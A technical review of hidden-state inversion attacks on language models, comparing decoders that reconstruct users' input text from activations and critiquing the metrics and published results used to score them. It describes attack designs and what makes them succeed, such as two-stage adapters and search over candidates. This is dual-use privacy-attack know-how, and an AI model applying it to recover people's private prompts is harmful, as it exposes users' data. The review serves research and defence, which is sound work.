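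Denkowski and Lavie (2011), in *Meteor 1.3*, tuned METEOR's settings to agree better with human rankings of translations. Their English settings make the penalty 0.6 × (chunks/pairs)^0.2, which would give the swapped sentence about 0.48 instead of 0.94. Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*, part of the widely used Python language-processing toolkit NLTK, keeps the 2005 settings as defaults. Versions of METEOR before 1.3 removed punctuation before scoring, which would hide many of the errors in recovered programming code.

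Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed 2,834 papers that used ROUGE and found that only 5% listed their settings. About a third named their software, and 76% of those citations were to packages that sometimes computed wrong scores. Grusky also scored one simple news summariser under different settings. Reducing words to their stems before scoring (stemming) raised ROUGE-L by 1.31 points, and reporting recall instead of F1 raised it by 9.92. The choice between recall and F1 matters much less for a decoder that returns one token per position, because its output is about as long as the true text. Stemming matters for any decoder because it counts an error such as "kill" for "killed" as a match.

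### From single tokens to whole texts

A decoder can have high token accuracy and still recover very few texts perfectly. If each token has probability p of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting all N tokens right is pᴺ. A decoder with 95% accuracy would therefore recover a 32-token text perfectly about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Even with 99% accuracy, it would recover a 500-token prompt perfectly less than 1% of the time.

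Real errors tend to cluster, so more texts are recovered perfectly than this calculation predicts. Słowikowski and Majewski used a search attack to recover 450 ten-token prompts from the last layer of GPT-2 small. They got 542 of the 4,500 tokens wrong, an accuracy of about 88%. If the errors had been independent, about 28% of the prompts would have been recovered perfectly, but 66.9% were. The errors were all in about 149 prompts, an average of 3.6 each.

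Their method makes errors especially likely to cluster. It recovers tokens from left to right and runs the model on the tokens found so far, so one wrong token makes the calculation wrong for those that follow. Decoders that return every token in one pass don't have this problem, but their errors can still cluster. An unfamiliar surname may be four tokens long, all hard to recover, and a decoder trained on news may make errors throughout a page of code. Suppose half of all texts are recovered perfectly and the other half with 90% accuracy. The average is still 95%, but about 52% of 32-token texts would now be perfect.

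In principle, texts of this length that average 95% could have any exact-match rate from 0 to 95%. The rate would be 0 if every text had an error or two, and 95% if all the errors fell in one text in twenty. Exact match therefore has to be measured directly. It also depends heavily on length, so a rate for ten-token prompts can't be compared with one for whole documents.

### Errors that matter more than their score

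In the example, "ten white pills" would be a dangerous mistake in a medical record. Under ROUGE and token accuracy, it counts as one wrong word in eight, the same as "gave a patient" instead of "gave the patient". The wrong article gets a lower BLEU score (0.50, against 0.59 for "ten white pills") because it is nearer the middle of the sentence and breaks more four-word runs. Both outputs score 0.865 under METEOR's original definition. In Krishna's code, the output with the wrong article scores only 0.84, because the code pairs repeated words starting from the end of the sentence and so matches the output's remaining "the" to the wrong "the" in the original.

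Common words also make up much of any text, so they dominate the average, and two attacks with an accuracy of 88% could reveal very different things. In Słowikowski and Majewski's search, the tokens that failed most often were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Their embeddings lie close to many others, so a small error is enough to select the wrong token. Names, technical terms and digits failed least, so the average understates how much sensitive material the search recovers. For a trained decoder, the average is more likely to overstate this, because rare names may be missing from the decoder's auxiliary text.

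When the decoder is fluent, ROUGE scores alone can also be misleading about which model's hidden states reveal more. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) used a language model to reconstruct 16-token passages from a single hidden state. They scored the results with ROUGE and asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate how well each preserved the people, places and other entities in the original. With the same decoder, passages reconstructed from Gemma-7B's hidden states had a higher ROUGE-1 than those from Mistral-7B's (0.64 against 0.55) but a lower entity score (0.64 against 0.75).

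A language model can also predict a word from the words that usually come before it. After recovering "the nurse gave the", it may well write "patient" without using the hidden state. Fixed templates make it even easier to score well this way. Qin and colleagues show a programming example with "Question" and "Answer" headings, and a decoder that has learned such headings can supply them for every text.

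### Scoring sensitive words and measuring guesswork

One remedy is to score only the words that matter, as Qin and colleagues did with the twelve kinds of sensitive detail they had marked in news articles. They compared their usual decoder, trained on news with random alternatives for these details, with one trained on news in which labels such as "person" replaced them. The two had almost the same ROUGE-L on the PIQA questions, 82.9 and 83.8, but on the sensitive details in news, the first scored 95.6 and the second 74.2. The second decoder had seen far fewer real names and numbers in training, and this weakness didn't show up in the PIQA scores.

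Denkowski and Lavie took a milder approach in Meteor 1.3. They listed 93 very common English words and punctuation marks and gave every other word three times as much weight. This reduces the influence of "the" and "of", but a wrong dose still lowers the score no more than a wrong colour does.

The other remedy is to compare the decoder with a control that makes the same kind of guess without seeing any hidden states. For a decoder that picks one token per position, the simplest control always returns the most frequent token in the auxiliary text. If that token is "the", the control gets two of the eight words in the nurse sentence right. Its token accuracy, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are all 0.25, and its METEOR is 0.125. A decoder that scored 0.30 on this sentence would have recovered very little. On names and numbers alone, the control would score zero.

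This control is too weak for a decoder built from a language model, which can guess much better than that. A fairer test is to give the same decoder hidden states from an unrelated text and score its output against the original. Any remaining score comes from the decoder's knowledge of language or from chance overlap. Zhao and colleagues include a broadly similar check, comparing representations with the text decoded from them, and conclude that their reconstructions rely mainly on the hidden state.

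## Five decoders compared on the same layer

The only direct comparison of these five designs appears to be a short experiment in the appendix to Chen and colleagues' 2024 paper. They tried to recover text from the hidden states that LLaMA2-chat-7B produces after the sixth of its 32 layers. The text came from PIQA, a set of everyday practical questions. All five decoders had been trained on the same altered news articles, so none had been trained on questions of this kind.

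The scores below are out of 100. Token recovery is the measure that the paper labels token accuracy, although it probably ignores word order.

| Decoder | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Token recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 83.54 ± 1.16 | 88.58 ± 0.69 | 83.92 ± 0.78 |
| Bidirectional GRU | 82.91 ± 0.72 | 88.03 ± 0.18 | 83.21 ± 0.55 |
| LSTM | 80.72 ± 0.64 | 86.76 ± 0.20 | 80.92 ± 0.65 |
| Linear map | 77.15 ± 0.93 | 86.88 ± 0.27 | 77.69 ± 0.72 |
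| Self-attention layer | 76.32 ± 1.53 | 85.46 ± 1.41 | 76.83 ± 1.62 |

All five decoders recover most of the text. In a 50-token question, the GRU would miss about 8 tokens, the linear map 11 and the attention layer 12. Chen and colleagues take the linear map's score as a sign of how much private information the hidden states contain, and this is the experiment's firmest result. The linear map decodes each state separately, so it can't guess a token from the ones before it, yet it recovers more than three quarters of the tokens.

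The GRU scored highest and was the default decoder in the other experiments. The best and worst decoders are 7.2 ROUGE-L points apart, a small difference compared with the effect of other choices an attacker makes. In another experiment, the GRU scored 82.9 on PIQA after training on the altered news and 95.0, about 12 points higher, after training on PIQA itself. Doing without the pretrained weights lowered the score by about 50 points.

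### How far the ranking holds

The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but its main results are averages over three random seeds, so they are probably standard deviations over three runs. If so, the 0.63-point difference between the two GRUs is smaller than the one-directional GRU's standard deviation of 1.16, and the experiment gives no evidence that reading later hidden states helps or hurts. If the difference is real, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 37 runs of each decoder.

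The LSTM scored 2.8 points below the GRU, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 5.2 points from Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances. The LSTM is probably the weaker of the two in this set-up, but five decoders make ten pairs, and about one pair in 30 would show a gap this clear by chance. The GRU's lead over the linear map is more certain, with an interval of 4.0 to 8.8 points. The linear map and the attention layer scored too close together to tell which is better.

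On METEOR, the linear map slightly overtakes the LSTM, 86.88 to 86.76, and the range from best to worst shrinks to 3.1 points. The linear map scores 9.7 points higher on METEOR than on ROUGE-L, while the GRU scores only 5.0 higher. Perhaps more of the linear map's mistakes are near misses, such as "kill" for "killed", which METEOR accepts. Or its wrong tokens may often split one word into two. The extra words would lower precision, but METEOR gives precision little weight. The paper doesn't include a breakdown of errors that would show which explanation is right.

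The GRU's score also varies when Chen and colleagues repeat nominally the same test. Its ROUGE-L on PIQA was 83.54 in the decoder comparison, 82.91 in the experiment on training text, 82.83 in the main comparison of attacks, and 80.50 in a test of the "Not-too-far" assumption, for a client who had done no earlier fine-tuning. This 3.0-point range is larger than the gap between the GRU and the LSTM, and a score of 80.50 would have put the GRU just behind the LSTM.

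A small test sample is a more likely cause of these differences than rounding the target model's weights. By default, each run tested the attack on five batches of two texts every 200 training steps and stopped at 600 steps, for a total of about 30 texts. Rounding doesn't explain the differences, because the GRU scored 82.83 on the unrounded LLaMA2, 82.44 with weights rounded to 8 bits (the normal setting, used to save memory) and 82.07 at 4 bits.

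### Errors in the published tables

The default GRU scored 82.91 ± 0.72 in the experiment on training text, and the bidirectional GRU has exactly the same score in the decoder comparison. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the default GRU's score into the wrong column. If the two columns are swapped, the bidirectional GRU came first. The two decoders are about level either way, so the mistake would matter mainly to anyone who cites the paper as evidence that a one-directional GRU is better than a bidirectional one.

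Other tables in the paper contain clearer errors, which affect anyone checking the GRU's scores on PIQA. The appendix table of ROUGE-1 and token recovery has columns in the wrong order, as the mismatch on news text suggested. For LLaMA2, the errors are in the four rows for the decoder alone and three versions of the full attack. Under the PIQA heading, the decoder's ROUGE-1 is 65.43, close to its ROUGE-L on programming examples in the main results (65.08). The score that fits PIQA, 83.07, is under the news heading. The token recovery next to it is 83.53, within half a point of the GRU's 83.92 in the decoder comparison.

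The rows for rival attacks on LLaMA2 and all the GPT2-large rows are in the right order. The ChatGLM3 rows conflict with the main results in a different pattern, so the mistake there could be in either table. Most of the token columns are also headed "Meteor", although the caption and the text describe them as token scores.

The main results appear to swap the METEOR scores for PIQA and Wikipedia text. They list the GRU at 96.57 on PIQA and 89.06 on Wikipedia text, but its PIQA score is about eight points lower in the rounding experiment (88.57) and the decoder comparison (88.58). The full attack's scores are also consistent with a swap. The main results list it at 99.46 on PIQA and 98.03 on Wikipedia text, while the rounding experiment gives 97.97 on PIQA.

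After these corrections, the GRU's three scores in the decoder comparison agree with the rest of the paper. The scores for the LSTM, the linear map and the attention layer on this test appear only once, so they cannot be checked in the same way.

### What else could have produced the order

All the scores come from one model, one early layer and one test set. At layer 6, most of a token's identity may still be in its own hidden state, which would suit simple decoders. Deeper in the model, a decoder that can compare neighbouring states might have a larger advantage, so the same order may not hold at layer 20.

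The scores also reflect both how well a decoder reads hidden states and how well it applies what it learned from news to practical questions. The second ability matters a great deal, since training on PIQA removed about 70% of the GRU's shortfall. A large decoder could fit the news articles better than a small one and still do worse on PIQA, and this could have happened to the linear map, which has over 11 times as many weights as the GRU. Testing all five decoders on unseen news as well would have shown whether the linear map was worse at reading hidden states or only at handling unfamiliar kinds of text.

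Chen and colleagues don't report most of the decoders' widths, how long each decoder trained, or whether they chose a separate learning rate for each one. They do report careful tuning, but for a separate experiment that compares whole attacks. If they chose training settings that suited the GRU and reused them for the other decoders, part of the GRU's lead comes from those settings.

The comparison also can't separate the effects of context and tanh, either of which could explain the GRU's lead over the linear map. The attention layer can use every state in the text but has no tanh, and it didn't beat the linear map. This suggests that access to other states isn't enough by itself. The recurrent networks may have gained mainly from tanh and the gates, and little from context.

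The LSTM's lower score is inconclusive because it may reflect slower learning. An LSTM multiplies new information by its input gate and then by its output gate. Both gates are close to 0.5 at the start of training, so about a quarter of the new signal gets through, compared with about half in a GRU. This could slow the LSTM's learning on a task in which the newest state matters most. This explanation is a guess, and longer training would test it.

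### What the GRU uses

Chen and colleagues ran two follow-up experiments to find out how the GRU recovers so much. The first produced the attribution maps, which use gradients to calculate how much the decoder's output for each recovered token would change if each hidden state changed slightly. A heatmap shows the result for every pair of positions. In one PIQA example, the GRU relied mainly on each token's own hidden state and a little on the few before it.

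The linear map's high score supports the conclusion that the GRU works mainly from individual states. But the GRU's narrow focus comes partly from its design. If the update gate stays at 0.5, the part of the carried vector that came from any one state halves at each step, so only about 6% is left after four more tokens. The network can learn to keep information for longer, but only if doing so lowers its training loss. The maps therefore show how this decoder used the hidden states, but more distant states may still contain useful information.

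Gradients can also miss effects, because they measure the response to very small changes. A gate that is almost fully open or closed barely responds to a small change in its input, even if a large change would reverse it. A more direct test would be to set the GRU's carried vector to zero before every token and score the output again. A large drop in the score would mean that earlier states matter, although some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar zero vectors, because in training the GRU starts from zero only at the first token.

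The second follow-up experiment compressed the hidden states with one matrix and expanded them again with another. The two matrices were trained on the altered news and inserted after layer 6, so the later layers of LLaMA2 received the expanded states. The attack used the compressed vectors as input.

| Numbers per token | Share of the original width | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8% | about 40 |
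| 128 | 3.1% | over 60 |
| 4,096 (no compression) | 100% | about 83 |

It isn't surprising that 32 numbers can identify many tokens, since 15 bits are enough to pick one out of 32,000. It is more interesting that the compression method preserved so much token identity when it wasn't trained specifically to do so. Matrices that learn to copy whole states keep the directions in which the states vary most, whether or not those directions distinguish tokens. A matrix trained to distinguish tokens would probably do better, so 40 likely underestimates what 32 numbers can reveal.

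In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) report a similar result for GPT-2, a much smaller model with 768 numbers per hidden state. They kept only the 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the states varied most. At layer 6, a search attack that accounted for the compression still recovered 51% of the tokens, averaged over the three sizes.

Chen and colleagues also measured LLaMA2's perplexity (roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step) on PIQA. Going from 32 numbers to 128 raised the attack's ROUGE-L score sharply but improved perplexity only modestly. They conclude that token identity needs fewer dimensions than the information a model uses to predict the next word. That may well be right, but ROUGE-L and perplexity have different scales, so their rates of improvement can't be compared directly. Some of the damage to perplexity may also come from the later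 layers never having been trained on compressed states.

### Why the attention layer may have scored lowest

If each position in a self-attention layer attends only to its own state, the layer just multiplies that state by a series of matrices, which is a linear map. A wide enough attention layer can therefore do anything the linear map can, so its low score must come from its width, its training or the change from news to PIQA. It scored only 0.8 points below the linear map, as one would expect if it had learned to do much the same thing.

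The explanations that follow are untested. The first is that the attention layer had difficulty learning to give the right state enough weight. Its weights are nearly equal at the start of training, so in a 50-token text each token's own state contributes about 2% of the total. In the GRU, the newest state initially makes up about half of the vector. Both can learn a better balance, but the attention layer starts further from it.

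The layer may also have lacked the positional encoding it needs to learn a rule such as "use the previous state". Even with positional encoding, it isn't built to favor nearby states and must learn to do so from examples.

This makes the amount of training text another possible cause. The news dataset's 19,665 passages may be enough for a GRU but too few for the attention layer, which must learn where to attend as well as how to decode. The attention layer had the largest spread across runs on all three measures, which is consistent with some runs having learned more than others by the time training ended. But with so few runs, the spread itself is uncertain.

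### An experiment that could separate these explanations

Changing one part of a decoder at a time would show which explanation is right.

| Decoder to add | What it tests | Result in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Token-wise MLP with tanh, width 256 | Whether the GRU gains from tanh and not from context | Scores about as well as the GRU |
| Attention with a residual connection | Trouble concentrating on a token's own state | Clearly beats plain attention |
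| Attention with a positional encoding | Missing information about word order | Clearly beats plain attention |
| Attention limited to the current state and the four before it | No preference for nearby states | Clearly beats plain attention |
| Plain attention and a GRU, each with five times as much text | Too little training text | Attention catches up while the GRU barely improves |

The token-wise MLP matters most because it is relevant to the whole ranking, not just the attention layer. It would have about 9.2 million weights, close to the GRU's 11.5 million. If it scored 83, the earlier hidden states would be adding almost nothing. A score of 77 would mean they account for most of the GRU's lead over the linear map.

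The experiment should also include an attention layer with both a residual connection and a positional encoding, because some of the layer's problems may overlap. If the layer can't distinguish the previous state from the others, being able to ignore those others helps little.

The comparison should test every decoder on the same texts, so that an unusually hard question affects all of them equally. Each decoder should have its own learning rate, chosen on news articles held out from its training. Testing on both unseen news and PIQA would separate skill at decoding from the ability to handle new kinds of text, and repeating the runs at a deep layer would show whether context becomes more useful there. Ten or more runs per decoder would be practical, because the decoders are much smaller than LLaMA2 and can share one set of saved hidden states.

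### Work since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison, and some later researchers simply adopted the GRU. In *DualGuard*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one on Wikipedia text and used it to attack three other models, each split after its first two or three layers. Without a defence, ROUGE-L ranged from 64 for Qwen2-1.5B on programming examples to 91 for Llama 3.2 1B on dialogues. The GRU therefore works on more than one model, but these results don't show whether another decoder would have done better.

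*Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) compares decoders that are all six-layer transformers. One has the same architecture as the model under attack, and the others follow Mistral and Qwen2.5. All of them did very well on the attacker's own training text, but the decoders with a different architecture did far worse on the victim's text. Their perplexity was between 24 and 120 against GPT2-XL, the best case, and could exceed 1,000 against Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B. A test on the attacker's text alone would have missed this, which is another reason to score decoders on both. The good results for the matching architecture also suggest that attention can work for inversion, and that the weakness in the 2024 comparison comes from using a single bare layer.

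*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) also uses a six-layer transformer, but that transformer has to reconstruct a whole passage from the last token's hidden state, so its scores shouldn't be ranked with the others.

Politis and Pappas come closest to a new comparison, attacking the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers. They first confirmed that their version of the 2024 attack gave the same tokens as the original code in all 3,072 paired tests. The recurrent decoder alone then recovered 91.67% of the tokens in 32-token Wikipedia passages. In a separate experiment on Wikipedia text, a linear map recovered 63.25%.

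The two experiments used different training text and test passages, and the linear map's score varies widely with the set-up, so the results don't establish that recurrent decoders are 28 points better. On longer Wikipedia passages, the linear map recovered 82.50% of tokens at a length of 64 and 90.22% at 128, possibly because longer passages gave it more examples to learn from.

Their linear map also differs in design from the one in the 2024 comparison. It converts each hidden state into an estimated token embedding, then picks the vocabulary entry whose embedding points in the most similar direction. The map needs only about 0.6 million weights for GPT-2. It can recover tokens that never occurred in the training text because it uses the model's own embedding table instead of learning a separate row for each token.

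Politis and Pappas used this linear map to propose 32 candidates for each position, then ran those candidates through GPT-2's early layers to see which best matched the observed states. This recovered 94.20% of the tokens, more than the recurrent decoder recovered on the same passages, even though they fitted the map on only 32 short documents. They caution that each attack had its own computing budget, so the results don't rank the attacks at equal compute. Still, an attacker who can run the early layers may gain more by checking a simple decoder's guesses than by switching to a better decoder.

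## Decoders that generate text, from many states or from one

The decoders compared so far choose a token for each hidden state independently. A generating decoder produces one token at a time, and each depends on the hidden states and the tokens already generated. Researchers usually build one from a language model pretrained on ordinary text. That training makes it possible to decode text from a single hidden state, without a separate state for each token. It also means that the decoder can produce a fluent, believable sentence with the wrong name or number.

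### How a generating decoder works

Let H stand for all the hidden states the attacker has. A position-wise decoder gives a text x the probability

p(x | H) = Πₜ p(xₜ | H)

where Π means multiplying over all positions. A generating decoder uses

p(x | H) = Πₜ p(xₜ | H, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The extra terms help the decoder avoid errors such as "the the". During training, the decoder usually gets the true earlier words at each step (a method called teacher forcing) and learns to predict the next word with the same cross-entropy loss as before. In an attack, it has only the earlier words it generated itself, so one mistake can lead to others.

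The decoder also has to learn to keep track of which states it has already decoded and when to stop. Otherwise, it can skip a sentence or write one twice. But it needs neither the target model's tokeniser nor one state per token.

A pretrained language model takes token embeddings as input, and another model's hidden states don't resemble them. Most designs therefore begin with a small trained network, called an adapter or projection module, that converts the hidden states into vectors the language model can use.

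Dong and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what the decoder's training contributes. The best reconstruction is the text x with the highest value of

p(H | x) × p(x)

The first factor is how well x accounts for the hidden states. The second is how likely x is as text, which the decoder learns from its training data. In a made-up example, the true text is "ten white pills", and the decoder's imperfect reading of the states favours "ten" over "two" by 5 to 1. If "two white pills" is 20 times as common in the training data, the combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "two", and the decoder writes the wrong dose. The same process corrects misread words in common phrases, so knowledge of language helps most with the words that were easiest to guess anyway. A decoder that read the states perfectly would rule out "two", and the second factor wouldn't matter.

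### A position-wise decoder against a generator

An early comparison of the two approaches came from literary studies. Copyright prevents libraries from publishing recent novels for computer analysis, so one proposal was to publish BERT's vector for each token instead. In *INVBERT*, Kugler, Münker and colleagues (2021) tested whether someone could reconstruct a book from those vectors.

InvBERT Classify, the position-wise decoder, is an MLP with about 24 million weights. It is designed for an attacker who has BERT's tokeniser, and it predicts one of BERT's tokens from each vector. InvBERT Seq2Seq, the generator, is a transformer with about 93 million weights. It is designed for an attacker who lacks BERT's tokeniser, so it uses its own. It generates each sentence token by token while attending to all of the sentence's vectors.

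Both decoders did best on action stories from a fan-fiction site, after training on 5.9 million lines of similar stories. The position-wise decoder reached a BLEU score of 0.9989 and recovered 99.3% of sentences perfectly. The generator reached 0.9797 and 91.7%, so it got about 12 times as many sentences wrong despite having almost four times as many weights.

The comparison favours the position-wise decoder because, with the tokeniser available, it doesn't have to match vectors to words. Kugler and colleagues also didn't tune either decoder's settings. Still, the result gives no reason to prefer a generator when the attacker has every state and the tokeniser.

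These scores may also be higher than they would be with a modern language model. BERT learns by filling in masked words, so its final vector at each position has to predict the word at that position, whereas the last layer of a model like LLaMA has to predict the next word.

Kugler and colleagues also trained versions on a thousandth of the text, whose mistakes are easier to study. Given a *Harry Potter* quotation about how a man treats "his inferiors, not his equals", the position-wise decoder returned "his enemies, not his friends". In another quotation it replaced "pudding" with "dinner". A decoder can therefore make plausible errors without generating text, probably because BERT gives similar vectors to words that could fill the same gap. Each of those errors affected only its own position, whereas the generator failed to recover the sentence at all and repeated "a little" four times.

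### Translating hidden states into text

In their black-box attack, Dong and colleagues treat hidden states as a foreign language and train a translator on pairs of states and texts. The translator is T5-base, a language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. A projection module first converts the target model's states to the width and form that T5's encoder expects. Adding this module improved the token F1 score by 32.8% on states from the middle of GPT-2.

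The main target was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at its middle layer. After one pass through Instruction-2M, a collection of short prompts, the translator had these scores:

| Test text | Average tokens | BLEU | ROUGE | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-2M, unseen prompts | 26 | 92.7 | 0.97 | 96.9 | 61.4% |
| NoRobots | 89 | 51.3 | 0.64 | 65.8 | 13.0% |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 | 47.0 | 0.67 | 72.9 | 0% |

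On short prompts of a familiar kind, the attack recovers most texts word for word. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop on the other two sets to longer prompts and unfamiliar text. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the attack has a higher F1 score on SyntheticGPT than on NoRobots, even though SyntheticGPT's prompts are twice as long.

For longer prompts, they trained the translator on NoRobots, a set of about 9,500 general-purpose examples, some thousands of tokens long. After ten passes, it scored a token F1 of 88.8 on questions people sent to mental-health counsellors.

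The training settings made a large difference. When the target was Llama-3.3-70B, a translator limited to 256 tokens per training example scored 55.6 on the counselling questions. Raising the limit to 512 increased the score to 90.8, and the translator recovered two of the 100 questions perfectly. Anyone who had tried only 256, the best limit for the 8B model, could have concluded that input is much harder to recover from the larger model.

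The translator did badly on programming prompts. When one contained a database table, the output was full of unknown-token markers. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a lack of similar training examples, but T5's vocabulary may be part of the problem. It lacks some characters common in code, such as curly brackets, so T5 can't output them however many examples it is trained on. A position-wise decoder that uses the target's vocabulary doesn't have this limit.

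Gaps in generated reconstructions are also hard to notice. Dong and colleagues found that the translator sometimes left out entire sentences, usually from the middle or end of a prompt, while the rest remained fluent. Their white-box search attacks fail more visibly, leaving stray foreign words or symbols where the search couldn't find the right token.

### A two-stage attack

Shu, Li and colleagues (2025) use two networks in *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs*. The first tries to convert hidden states from deeper in the model back into something like token embeddings, and the second, GPT2-XL, turns those into text. They train the first network separately, because training both from the start would disturb GPT2-XL's ability to write. They then train GPT2-XL on the converted states, and finally adjust both networks together.

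They tried several versions of the first network. In a test on T5, split after its first layer, a linear projection raised ROUGE from 0.535 to 0.597. An autoencoder, which learns to compress states and expand them again, lowered it slightly to 0.521. The gain therefore depended on the type of conversion, not on the separate stage itself.

The paper's abstract gives attack scores of 38% to 75% and an improvement of over 60% on the best earlier method. The 75% figure matches a score of 0.75 for states from block 45 of GPT2-XL. The improvement matches results on PersonaChat, a set of casual conversations, where the new attack had a ROUGE score of 0.563 and an older generating attack had 0.337. But the range leaves out the paper's results on Wikipedia sentences, where the new attack scored only 0.154.

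These Wikipedia results also show why cosine similarity is a poor measure of recovery. It is computed by using another language model to turn the original and the reconstruction into vectors, then comparing the two. The two-stage attack scored 0.868, but a rival attack in the same table scored 0.829 even though its output shared almost no words with the original (ROUGE 0.005).

PersonaChat sentences average only about 12 words, so a ROUGE of 0.563 is low for an attacker who has all the states. A likely reason is that the decoder recovers meaning better than word order. For example, it turned "deep sea or fresh water?" into "water borne or deep sea?" A decoder tied to one token per position would be less likely to make this mistake. Shu and colleagues didn't test a position-wise decoder on the same states, so the low score may also reflect the target models or the training.

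Recovery from a full set of states can be much better. An inverter in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* recovered every token in 94% of GPT-2 passages when it had the full sequence of states without added noise. The paper's main tests use passages of 32 or 64 tokens. If errors were independent, 94% exact match on 32-token passages would need a token accuracy of about 99.8%.

### A whole passage from one state

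In models with causal attention, only the last token's state can contain information about the entire text. The model is trained to predict the next token from that state, so training doesn't directly reward preserving the earlier words. Zhao and colleagues built Rep2Text to find out how many of those words a decoder can recover from that state.

Their adapter turns one hidden state h into k vectors, which the decoding model treats as the embeddings of k tokens. It first computes

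u = W₂ GELU(W₁ LN(h) + b₁) + b₂

LN rescales a vector to a standard size, and GELU is a smoother version of ReLU. The adapter cuts the long vector u into k pieces, each as wide as the decoding model's embeddings, and combines each piece with the original state:

eᵢ = LN(W_s h + gᵢ uᵢ)

The matrix W_s adjusts the width of h where necessary, and gᵢ is a learned number that controls how much of the new piece to add. The decoding model receives these vectors and a written instruction, then generates the passage.

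For 16-token passages and two models of width 4,096, the matrix shapes imply that the adapter has about 143 million weights, more than the whole linear decoder for LLaMA2. Nearly all of them are in W₂, which maps 2,048 numbers to 16 vectors of width 4,096. Results were best when k equalled the passage length and worse when k was twice that length.

Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages and left the decoding model unchanged. Training that model too, with 960,000 more passages, raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.03. The system therefore mostly has to learn how to convert the state, and an ordinary language model can do the rest.

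The table shows how recovery changes with length. In each row the same model is both the target and the decoder, and the last two columns are ratings by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Tokens | Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Entities | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 16 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 32 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
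| 64 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 16 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 128 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words, falls much faster than ROUGE-1. At 64 tokens, the decoder still recovers over a third of the words but only 13% of the pairs. It preserves the topic best, so a reader could usually use one state to tell what a long passage was about, but not to quote it.

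The ROUGE-1 score of 0.30 at 128 and 256 tokens probably overstates what the decoder recovered. Any two long English passages share many words, such as "the", "of" and "in", and the score stops falling where one would expect only this chance overlap to remain. Zhao and colleagues compare another similarity score at 256 tokens with a control, but the control used 16-token passages, which share fewer words by chance. A ROUGE-1 control at the same length would show how much of the 0.30 exceeds chance overlap.

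A hidden state from Llama 3.2 3B holds about 49,000 bits, and identifying 256 tokens takes only about 4,400, so lack of space doesn't explain the losses. Either the model's last state doesn't contain the words, or it contains them in a form that this decoder can't read.

### One state against all states in the same model

Most studies decode text from either one state or all of them, but they use different models and texts, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the extra states help. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried both on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They were studying verbalisers, language models that answer questions about another model's hidden states. Researchers use verbalisers to find out what a model knows or is doing, but a verbaliser could recover the input text from the states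 and answer from that.

The decoders were trained on 8.8 million web passages and then used to reconstruct short prompts about countries, athletes, products and stars. A copy of Llama 3.1 decoded either all the states or one, and T5-base decoded one. Reconstructions from all the states were very close to the original prompts, while those from a single state were much less accurate.

Li and colleagues then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama 3.1, which had no access to the hidden states, and asked it questions. The table shows the share it answered correctly from the reconstructed text and from the original.

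| Question | Original text | From all states | From one state, Llama 3.1 | From one state, T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Country's food | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

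Text reconstructed from all the states was as useful as the original for answering every question. Question answering tests the recovery of sensitive content better than ROUGE does, because the answer usually depends on one name. If the decoder had replaced names with plausible alternatives, the scores would have fallen sharply, as they did for text reconstructed from a single state.

The single-state scores still include some lucky answers. There are only a few major sports, so a decoder can recover the wrong athlete and name the right sport, and the sport question has the highest scores. A decoder that recovers the wrong star has little chance of naming the right constellation.

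With one state, T5-base averaged about 30% and Llama 3.1 about 25%, although Llama 3.1 is many times larger. The 2026 side-channel attack on edge devices also uses a T5 decoder for a single state. For this task, an encoder to process the input may matter more than a large language model to write the output.

### How much the decoder supplies itself

Zhao and colleagues ran the most direct test of this on 16-token passages, with Mistral-7B as the target and Llama 3.2 3B as the decoder. They trained one adapter on matching pairs of states and passages, and another on pairs scrambled so that each state came with an unrelated passage. The second adapter could learn what Wikipedia text is generally like, but not how states relate to words.

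ROUGE-L was 0.474 with matching pairs and 0.076 with scrambled pairs, so general knowledge of Wikipedia can't produce these reconstructions by itself. But the difference between the scores doesn't measure exactly how much the state contributed, because a decoder that has recovered a few words can guess others from them.

The training losses give a better estimate, because teacher forcing supplies the true earlier words in both cases. A decoder that spread its probability evenly over 120,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.7 nats per token. The loss was 3.08 with scrambled pairs and 1.33 with matching pairs. The drop from 11.7 to 3.08 comes from knowledge of language and the earlier words. The further drop of 1.75 comes from the hidden state and equals about 2.5 bits per token.

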